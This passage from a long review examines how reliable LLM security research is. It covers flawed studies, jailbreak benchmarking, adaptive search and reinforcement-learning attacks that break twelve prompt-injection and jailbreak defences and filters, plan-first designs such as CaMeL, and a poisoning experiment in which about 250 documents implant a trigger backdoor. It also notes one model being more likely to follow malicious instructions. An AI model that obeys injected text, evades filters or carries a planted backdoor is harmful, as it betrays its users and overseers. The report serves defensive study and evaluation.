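Evertz and colleagues ran four sets of experiments to find out how much such flaws can matter. In the first, they compared model versions. They rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful posts, whose inventors had identified their model only as "GPT-4", and ran it on three versions. Accuracy was 88.7 percent with a June 2023 version, 77.2 percent with a January 2024 preview and 82.5 percent with GPT-4.1.

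Accuracy hides part of the difference. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the method flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The June 2023 version had a precision of 87 percent, a recall of 82 percent and an F1 of 0.84. The preview had a higher precision, 96 percent, but caught only 41 percent of the hateful posts, and its F1 was 0.57. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4.1 is a separate model and the team elsewhere lists the preview under GPT-4 Turbo. But a reader who knows only the name "GPT-4" might easily pick the wrong one.

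The team then tested resistance to attack by giving each model a secret key, with instructions to keep it confidential, and making about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of jailbreak, prompt injection and similar attacks. The attempts succeeded 4.6 percent of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1 percent of the time against a later version, so the update had made the model easier to attack, or at least no safer. Chance could explain the differences between the two versions of GPT-4 (9.6 and 8.1 percent) and among the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo (1.8 to 2.3 percent).

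Open models come in compressed copies as well. Quantisation stores a model's internal numbers with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller computer. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on copies from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. Some of the results, as the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
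| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4 | 58.2 | 63.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9 | 29.6 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 21.2 |

They conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. The results for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 fit this, but the Llama 2 copy from Ollama was least vulnerable at 2 bits. A safer conclusion is that compression can change the result a great deal, in ways that are hard to predict. Two researchers who both say they tested "CodeLlama 7B at 4 bits" could accurately report different success rates, one 15 percent and the other 58 percent.

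To measure the effect of data leakage, the team trained a small model, CodeT5+, to recognise vulnerable code in three public datasets, then trained it again with part of the test set mixed into the training data. With 20 percent of the test set leaked, F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost in a straight line as they leaked more. Leakage alone could therefore explain a new detector's 0.05 lead over an older one. The experiment probably overstates the usual effect, though, because CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked examples ten times, with the answers attached, whereas a large model may have been trained on a test item only once, among an enormous amount of other text.

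Evertz and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on one of the datasets, PrimeVul. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 notes by programmers and 100 functions from the dataset, and no model completed any of them, even roughly. They also searched the web archives listed in the paper on GPT-3 and found no pages from the dataset's projects. They call these results strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case. That seems too confident, because a model can benefit from training on a text without being able to reproduce it, and later models were trained on much more than GPT-3 was. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every "likely" case of leakage is real.

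Context truncation cuts off code that exceeds a model's token limit, so the model can't find mistakes in that code. The work on this problem was a simple count. About half of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets are longer than 512 tokens, and about 29 percent are longer than 1,024. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer.

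In the model collapse experiment, a small code-writing model trained on 50,000 Python samples and then produced new samples to train its successor. The process ran for ten generations. Each generation's output was harder for the original model to predict, and the variation grew. This shows what can happen when models repeatedly train only on other models' output. However, reviewers applied the label "model collapse" to any training on model-written text, even though a single round with mostly human data may do little harm.

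### What a pitfall does to a finding

A paper's findings can still be correct if it has a pitfall. Evertz and colleagues did not rerun the 72 studies, and they say their experiments illustrate how pitfalls could affect results but do not estimate the damage in general. They also chose not to list each paper's pitfalls in a form that blames individual authors. A policymaker who relies on one of the 72 papers therefore has to check that paper directly.

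How much a pitfall matters depends on the claim. Suppose researchers report that an injected email made an assistant built on "GPT-4" hand over a confidential file in 40 percent of attempts, but they don't give the model's version number. The attack still shows that at least one version was vulnerable, but a company can't tell whether the 40 percent applies to the assistant it uses, and another team can't check the figure. The evidence also wouldn't support a claim that "LLMs" hand over files 40 percent of the time.

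The direction of the error also varies. Data leakage tends to make a model look better than it is. For example, if the model behind a filter for injected instructions had trained on the public list of attacks used to test it, the filter would score too high and buyers would overestimate their protection. Context truncation usually makes a model look worse, since a model given only half the code will miss flaws it might otherwise have caught. Model ambiguity does not change the original result, but makes it harder to verify or apply.

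The nine pitfalls also don't include testing a defence only against weak attacks, which is perhaps the most serious problem in research on defences.

### Papers that use models and papers that attack them

Only about half of the sampled papers study attacks on language models or the models' safety. The rest use models as tools to find software vulnerabilities, repair them, write secure code or generate test inputs that make programs crash. A high rate of flaws in those papers would give little reason to doubt the evidence for prompt injection or jailbreaks.

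The version that Evertz and colleagues presented at a conference in February 2026 lists 34 papers that use models as security tools and 38 on the security and safety of models themselves, with the rate of "present" labels for each topic. These rates correspond to 66 such labels in the first group and 68 in the second, or about 1.9 and 1.8 per paper. Research on the security and safety of models was therefore about as prone to these flaws as research that used models as tools.

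The comparison leaves out the ratings "partly" and "likely present", and the team doesn't break down individual pitfalls by group. The mix of pitfalls probably differs, because context truncation and leaked test sets are likely problems for programs that read code, while jailbreak studies are more exposed to unchecked marking, untested generalisation and missing version numbers. Nearly all the experiments on leakage and truncation concern code. The comparison of model versions and compressed copies is the most relevant to research on attacks.

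### What happened when others tried to repeat the work

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) tested findings directly by trying to reproduce them. It examined 85 papers, most of them on software engineering in general, from the 2024 editions of two of the same eight conferences. Of these, 18 used OpenAI's models and seemed to provide complete code and data, but only five had code and data complete enough to run. The study partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

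Five is a small number, and a failure to reproduce a result doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes turning published jailbreaks into working programs and comparing their success rates with the published ones. The six attacks that fell furthest short did so by an average of 16.2 percentage points. A more careful round of work reduced that average to 7.6 points and improved five of the six. Most of the gains came in complicated attacks whose descriptions left many settings unstated. So at least part of the shortfall came from gaps in the descriptions, and the original attacks were probably more effective than the first copies suggested.

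Another cause of disagreement is the definition of success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0 percent when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7 percent when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

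The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the absence of a refusal phrase was a poor test of success there. The language model isn't necessarily a reliable judge either, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with independent human labels. The judges didn't differ in any consistent direction. A third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes for an attack that the language model judged successful 37.3 percent of the time.

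Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. If each independent attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 90 independent attempts have about a 60 percent chance of at least one success. Papers that allow different numbers of attempts can therefore report very different rates for equally effective attacks. In tests on Vicuna by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 after they changed how many answers each attack could produce and how one of them searched.

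### Whether practice has changed

None of these later studies repeats the audit on security papers from 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct measure of change. Reviews of neighbouring fields show little sign of change. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 92 percent of 286 papers named the model they used, but only 16 percent gave the exact version. The 84 percent that did not is close to the 86 percent of security papers with model ambiguity, though the two reviews applied different rules and the 286 papers predate the review.

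The broadest evidence comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which examined 18,574 papers that test language models, mainly in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full stated when the tests took place. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts present conclusions about "AI" as a whole. In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a claim rose by 23 percent with each year of publication up to early 2026. If security research followed the same trend, the surrogate fallacy has become more common since the audit.

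They also found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time, by 10.45 points on a general capability index. That figure depends on estimated test dates for most papers. Among the 746 that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. Old models are common in attack research as well. Two of the three models that Nguyen and colleagues attacked, Llama 2 and Vicuna, date from 2023. A jailbreak's success against them is weak evidence that it would work against a current commercial model.

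Some work shows growing awareness of the problem. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, does not pool scores from different studies because the studies used different versions, prompts and numbers of retries. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a pilot study in which one auditor examined twelve papers, notes that several papers give results for a name such as "gpt-4o" without the date of the test, although the model behind the name can change within months.

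Better reporting would fix part of this. Evertz and colleagues ask researchers to give the exact model version, the access method and the date, and to check a sample of machine-made labels by hand. But outsiders can't fully verify what a commercial provider runs. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes tests run about three weeks apart on a Gemini model with the same public name, and acknowledges that its records cannot show which version produced the responses. OpenAI promises that a model with a fixed version number won't change in ways that affect its output, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown how far that promise holds.

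## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapt

The audit's nine pitfalls do not include testing a defence only against weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how far this can understate attack success rates. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tuned to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the retest found rates above 90 percent for most of the twelve.

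Papers on defences often rely on a static test, which runs the defence against a fixed list of known attacks. These attacks come from earlier work and fooled earlier models, and developers have often trained their defences on similar examples. A real attacker can study a defence after its release and try something that isn't on the list. Researchers studying attacks on image-recognition programs learned this a decade ago, when simple variants of known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image-recognition defences were then.

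### What the attackers could see

The team defines three levels of access. A white-box attacker can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. One kind of black-box attacker sees the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, and the other sees only the final answer.

All three can query the system, which the outsider in the email assistant example can't do. That outsider would first have to buy the same product and practise on a private copy.

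The team also assumes an attacker with ample computing power, because it wanted to test whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. By its standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. In practice the attacks were modest in scale, and the main automated one made at most 800 queries per test case.

### One loop, run in four ways

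Every attack in the study repeats four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for producing the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

The gradient method uses white-box access to work out which replacement words should push the model towards the forbidden output. It works well on images, where an attacker can change a pixel very slightly. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, and replacing even one can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. The team considers the method unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.

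In the reinforcement-learning method, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It sends a candidate attack, receives the response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions for each case, then adjusted the attacking model to favour whatever had scored well.

The search method keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts and uses one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite some of them. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a pass/fail result would not distinguish near misses from other failures. In the fourth method, people devise and revise the attacks themselves, in a contest with prizes.

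Automated scoring can be misleading. One attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

### What happened to each kind of defence

Three of the twelve defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. Static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Many of the successful texts presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's own task, so repeating the request didn't help. Reinforcement learning broke the third defence,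 RPO, which adds specially optimised wording to block jailbreaks, in 98 percent of cases, and the gradient method broke it in 96 percent.

Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against MetaSecAlign, and the search attack raised it to 96 percent. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks.

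Four of the defences are filters, separate models that inspect text for signs of attack. When the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded in at least 90 percent of cases against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71 percent against PIGuard. The texts that got through often read like routine company policy, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many legitimate messages.

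The last two defences rely on a secret check. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden word while it reads the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of tampering. The attackers got past it by redefining the terms of the user's task, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search attack beat MELON in 76 percent of cases on one model without information about how the defence worked, and in 95 percent with it.

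The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because the team ran most of the defences on the same models. The figures are percentages of test cases, except in the last column, which gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
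| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

Spotlighting barely helped Gemini even against the static attack. Its 1 percent attack success rate comes from combining it with MetaSecAlign, a model that already held the static attack to 5 percent on its own. The jump from 1 to more than 95 percent is real, but spotlighting contributed little to the low starting rate. GPT-5 Mini is clearer evidence against static tests. The static attack never succeeded against it, even with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases.

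The static and search columns aren't directly comparable, because the static attack is a single template, whereas the search attack counts as a success if any of up to 800 queries works. Most successes still came early, with a median of 13 queries against unprotected Gemini and 14 with spotlighting. PIGuard raised the median to 46, but the agent then completed barely half as many ordinary tasks.

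GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model. When it had an added defence, no search attack exceeded an 81 percent success rate. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would produce high success rates against it too, which is reasonable, but they didn't test this.

### Five hundred people and $20,000

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired a model with a task from AgentDojo, with or without a defence. Participants typed text that the agent would encounter while working, then watched its reasoning and actions. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They earned points for successful attacks, with a deduction for length, so they kept refining attacks that already worked.

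The human attackers defeated every challenge. The organisers counted 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them made separate attempts and the search attack ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

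Most submissions failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share that succeeded rounds to 0.0 percent, compared with 5.8 percent without it. In several other challenges, submissions succeeded more often against the defended agent. For example, 43.7 percent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with spotlighting, compared with 28.8 percent without it. This is not evidence that spotlighting makes agents less safe, because different people attempted each challenge and successful players resubmitted shorter versions of the same text. The number of challenges that players beat is more informative than the share of submissions that succeeded.

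### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1 percent success rate from one of Anthropic's tests and describes it as a meaningful risk. At that rate, the formula for repeated attempts given earlier yields about a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and published results show how far it is from true. The security firm Gray Swan measured how often its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. Two more sets of figures come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The table compares these figures with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

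| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding tasks | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If the success rate in scenario i is pᵢ, the average chance of a success within K attempts is

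1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^K

The chance of at least one success in repeated attempts, averaged over scenarios, can never exceed the figure from putting the average success rate into the formula for independent attempts. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer screen is an extreme case. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54 percent of the 2,800, or about 15 times. All the successes came in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 percent, enough for a better-than-even chance of at least one success within ten independent attempts. The rate in the other 13 scenarios was zero.

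An attacker who learns has the opposite effect, because the hundredth attempt draws on the previous 99. The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel did badly at first, then improved suddenly after finding a few partial successes.

### What zero successes can prove

The earlier bound of 1 percent after 300 failed attempts follows from a general rule. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one success.

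*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Across nine defensive set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was an output filter, ordinary program code that checks each reply before the user receives it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, so the upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/15,000, or one in 5,000.

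As before, the bound holds only if the attempts are independent and future attacks resemble the tested ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times. If 15,000 attempts were variations on 50 ideas, the bound would be nearer 3/50, or 6 percent. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a case in which the attacks changed. Anthropic's Claude Code resisted all 720 runs of a commissioned test, which gives a bound of about 0.4 percent. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded with different attacks in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small sample.

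The best reason to trust the output filter is therefore that it is fixed code, so no wording can make it ignore a secret it recognises. Its protection is limited because a developer can list a few passwords in advance but not every confidential fact in an inbox.

### How far the retest applies

Testing defences against attackers with unlimited resources may overstate the practical risk. This objection is partly answered by the fact that many defences fell within a few dozen tries and that people in the contest worked by hand. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) attributes the results to attackers who could see inside the model or find out exactly where a defence draws the line between what it allows and what it blocks. That explanation applies to the filters, because the search attack received each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary attacker would rarely have, but it doesn't fit the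 contest, whose participants saw only what the agent did.

The more serious difference is that the attacker in the retest saw the result of every attempt, while someone who emails a stranger's assistant may see nothing. Anthropic similarly calls the threat model in its own tests "deliberately permissive", arguing that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try. This is a good argument when a company has built the assistant for itself, but it is weaker for a mass-market product, because an attacker can buy a subscription, practise in private and send only what works.

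Other retests have found smaller increases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each defence. On one small model, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7 percent with static attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 points. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues broke all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50 percent. All of these studies found that static tests overstate how well defences work, but they differ on how much, probably because the attackers had different skills and budgets.

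Readers also can't use the rates to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own test where they could. A jailbreak defence and an injection filter therefore faced different tasks, attacks and definitions of success. Nasr and colleagues say that comparison wasn't their aim. They still recommend filters as a limited layer that stops unsophisticated attacks. Adding PIGuard to MetaSecAlign reduced the search attack's success from 96 to 64 percent, though the agent then completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

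### Designs that limit what a deceived model can do

The twelve defences all try to stop a model from obeying hostile text, or to catch the text before it can do damage. The alternative, in line with David C's advice on safeguards outside the model, is to restrict what can happen when the model obeys. Systems designed this way fix a plan before they read any outside text, so the text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

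The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to forward the invoice in Priya's latest message to the accounts department:

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: fetch Priya's latest message, find the invoice, send it to accounts.
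2. A second model reads the message and returns the name of the invoice. It has no tools and can't add steps.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every piece of data with its origin.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy, for instance a rule against sending internal files to outside addresses.

If the message contains a hidden instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger, the program won't follow it, because none of its steps does that. The instruction could still trick the second model into naming the payroll file as the invoice, and the policy would then have to catch the error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with sandboxing, which controls what a program may use. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still get confidential data sent out in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks each message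 against the origin of its contents.

Papers differ on how much usefulness such designs lose. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting the agent's tools, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. Nasr and colleagues say that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Both may be right, since the loss depends on the task. Forwarding an invoice is easy to plan in advance, but "Do whatever the client asks in her email" is hard to plan because the right steps depend on text that the planner must never see.

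Adaptive attacks on this type of system seem to gain less. *AutoDojo* (2026), which describes a tool that generates new attacks on a given defence, reports that CaMeL held the static attack to a single-digit success rate. Another defence, DRIFT, isolates suspected injections and applies rules to the agent's actions. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against it on all three models reported, but the highest rate was only 9.0 percent. AutoDojo's attack may be weaker than the one in the retest, so these figures are encouraging but not conclusive.

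CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is honest, the policy forbids the right things, and the interpreter has no errors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* finds a weakness in the last assumption, because CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and some of its features make it hard to guarantee where data will flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* points out that when several agents work together, an instruction planted in one agent's database can reach another agent. A hostile email can still make a summary false, since the second model has to read the email to summarise it. Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which also controls where information may flow.

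### Rates measured on 2026 models

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives the most detailed figures of these sources. The table shows the model's results against indirect injections with extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Attempts allowed | No added safeguards: attempts that succeeded | No added safeguards: scenarios broken | With safeguards: attempts that succeeded | With safeguards: scenarios broken |
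|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 in each of 14 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Web browsing | 10 in each of 129 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Gray Swan built the attacking tool for coding and computer use, and Anthropic designed the browsing test. The safeguards are filters that inspect incoming text. Browsing also has a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. Results vary widely with the setting. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.45 percent of coding attempts and 29.7 percent of browsing attempts.

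The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on the zero in the last row. By the rule of three, no failures in 129 scenarios puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.3 percent, and only for similar scenarios and attackers. The coding result needs similar caution, because the attacking tool was tuned on earlier models and attacks tuned to Opus 5 might succeed more often.

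The card also compares developers, using 1,130 attacks that people had devised against other models in a Gray Swan contest. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers helped to build the test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2 percent of single attempts and in 2.0 percent of cases within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent, and for Meta's Muse Spark the 15-attempt rate was 16.5 percent. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and its rivals' models as released to the public, including any protections, so the set-up didn't obviously favour Claude. But the list of attacks is fixed, so this is a static test, though an unusually hard one.

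OpenAI reports better results for its own models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses internally. It succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, but in only 0.05 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. The low figure covers direct injections, which the user types, and OpenAI had used the same attacker's output to train its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) says that, according to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent on direct injections and 97.13 percent on indirect ones. If that second-hand account is accurate, nearly 3 percent of the indirect attacks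 succeeded.

More recent models from Anthropic show the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) says that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 roughly matched the company's leading models against adaptive attackers. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly when operating a computer through its screen.

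There are fewer measurements by outsiders, and they cover slightly older models. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running with default safety settings, each revealed all three of the secrets it was meant to protect, two of them within ten rounds. The networking and security company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.7 percent of single prompts and 24.7 percent of conversations, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3.6 percent and 16.2 percent.

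Cisco's attacks mostly resemble jailbreaks, in which a user rephrases refused requests or plays a role, so their success rates don't apply to an assistant that reads a stranger's email. Persistence can change how models rank on resistance to these attacks. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, 64.9 percent of single prompts succeeded but only 30.9 percent of conversations. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversations from 88.3 to 43.5 percent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that no public benchmark or developer's report that Cisco reviewed shows differences of this kind, so a buyer would have to test the exact configuration it plans to use.

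## How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Data poisoning happens before training begins, months before prompt injections and jailbreaks can reach the running model. The most important row of the threat model here is access, meaning how much of the training data an outsider can control. Until recently, most researchers measured this as a percentage of the data. An experiment from October 2025 showed that a percentage is the wrong measure for at least one simple kind of backdoor, but it did not establish how likely an attack on a commercial model is to succeed.

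### Why a percentage made large models look safe

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly public web pages. A rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla research is to use about 20 tokens of text for each of the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By this rule, a model with 600 million parameters would be trained on about 12 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion parameters on about 260 billion tokens.

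Earlier work, such as a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, assumed that the attacker controls 0.1 percent of the training data. On that assumption, the attacker needs more poisoned documents for a larger model. If each document has 1,680 tokens, that means about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. The models with the most users would therefore be the hardest to poison.

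No experiment had established that an attack's success depends on the percentage of training documents that are poisoned rather than the number. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the same percentage always meant the same number of documents, and their results couldn't show which mattered. There was also reason to doubt the assumption, because larger models learn from fewer examples, which might make up for poisoned documents being a smaller share of their training data.

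### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents independently of the amount of training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72 models.

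The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because it appears during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training.

To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i,

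perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents but raised perplexity by more than 200 with 250. The team tried only three numbers of documents, and the smallest that worked was 250, so the true minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

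The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the training data was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035 percent for the smallest model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 percent for the largest

If the attack's success had depended on the percentage of training documents that were poisoned, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

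### Other backdoors, and damage without a trigger

Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after three Latin words. This time they continued training a half-trained open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, although the attack needed more of them when many appeared in the same training step.

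They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training. Here the backdoor was more harmful: Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with dangerous requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language switch worked more than 80 percent of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. The curve they fitted to those results is

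success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, a hundredfold larger dataset requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same 80 percent, which explains the word "near-constant" in the title. The team warns that other formulas would fit the data as well.

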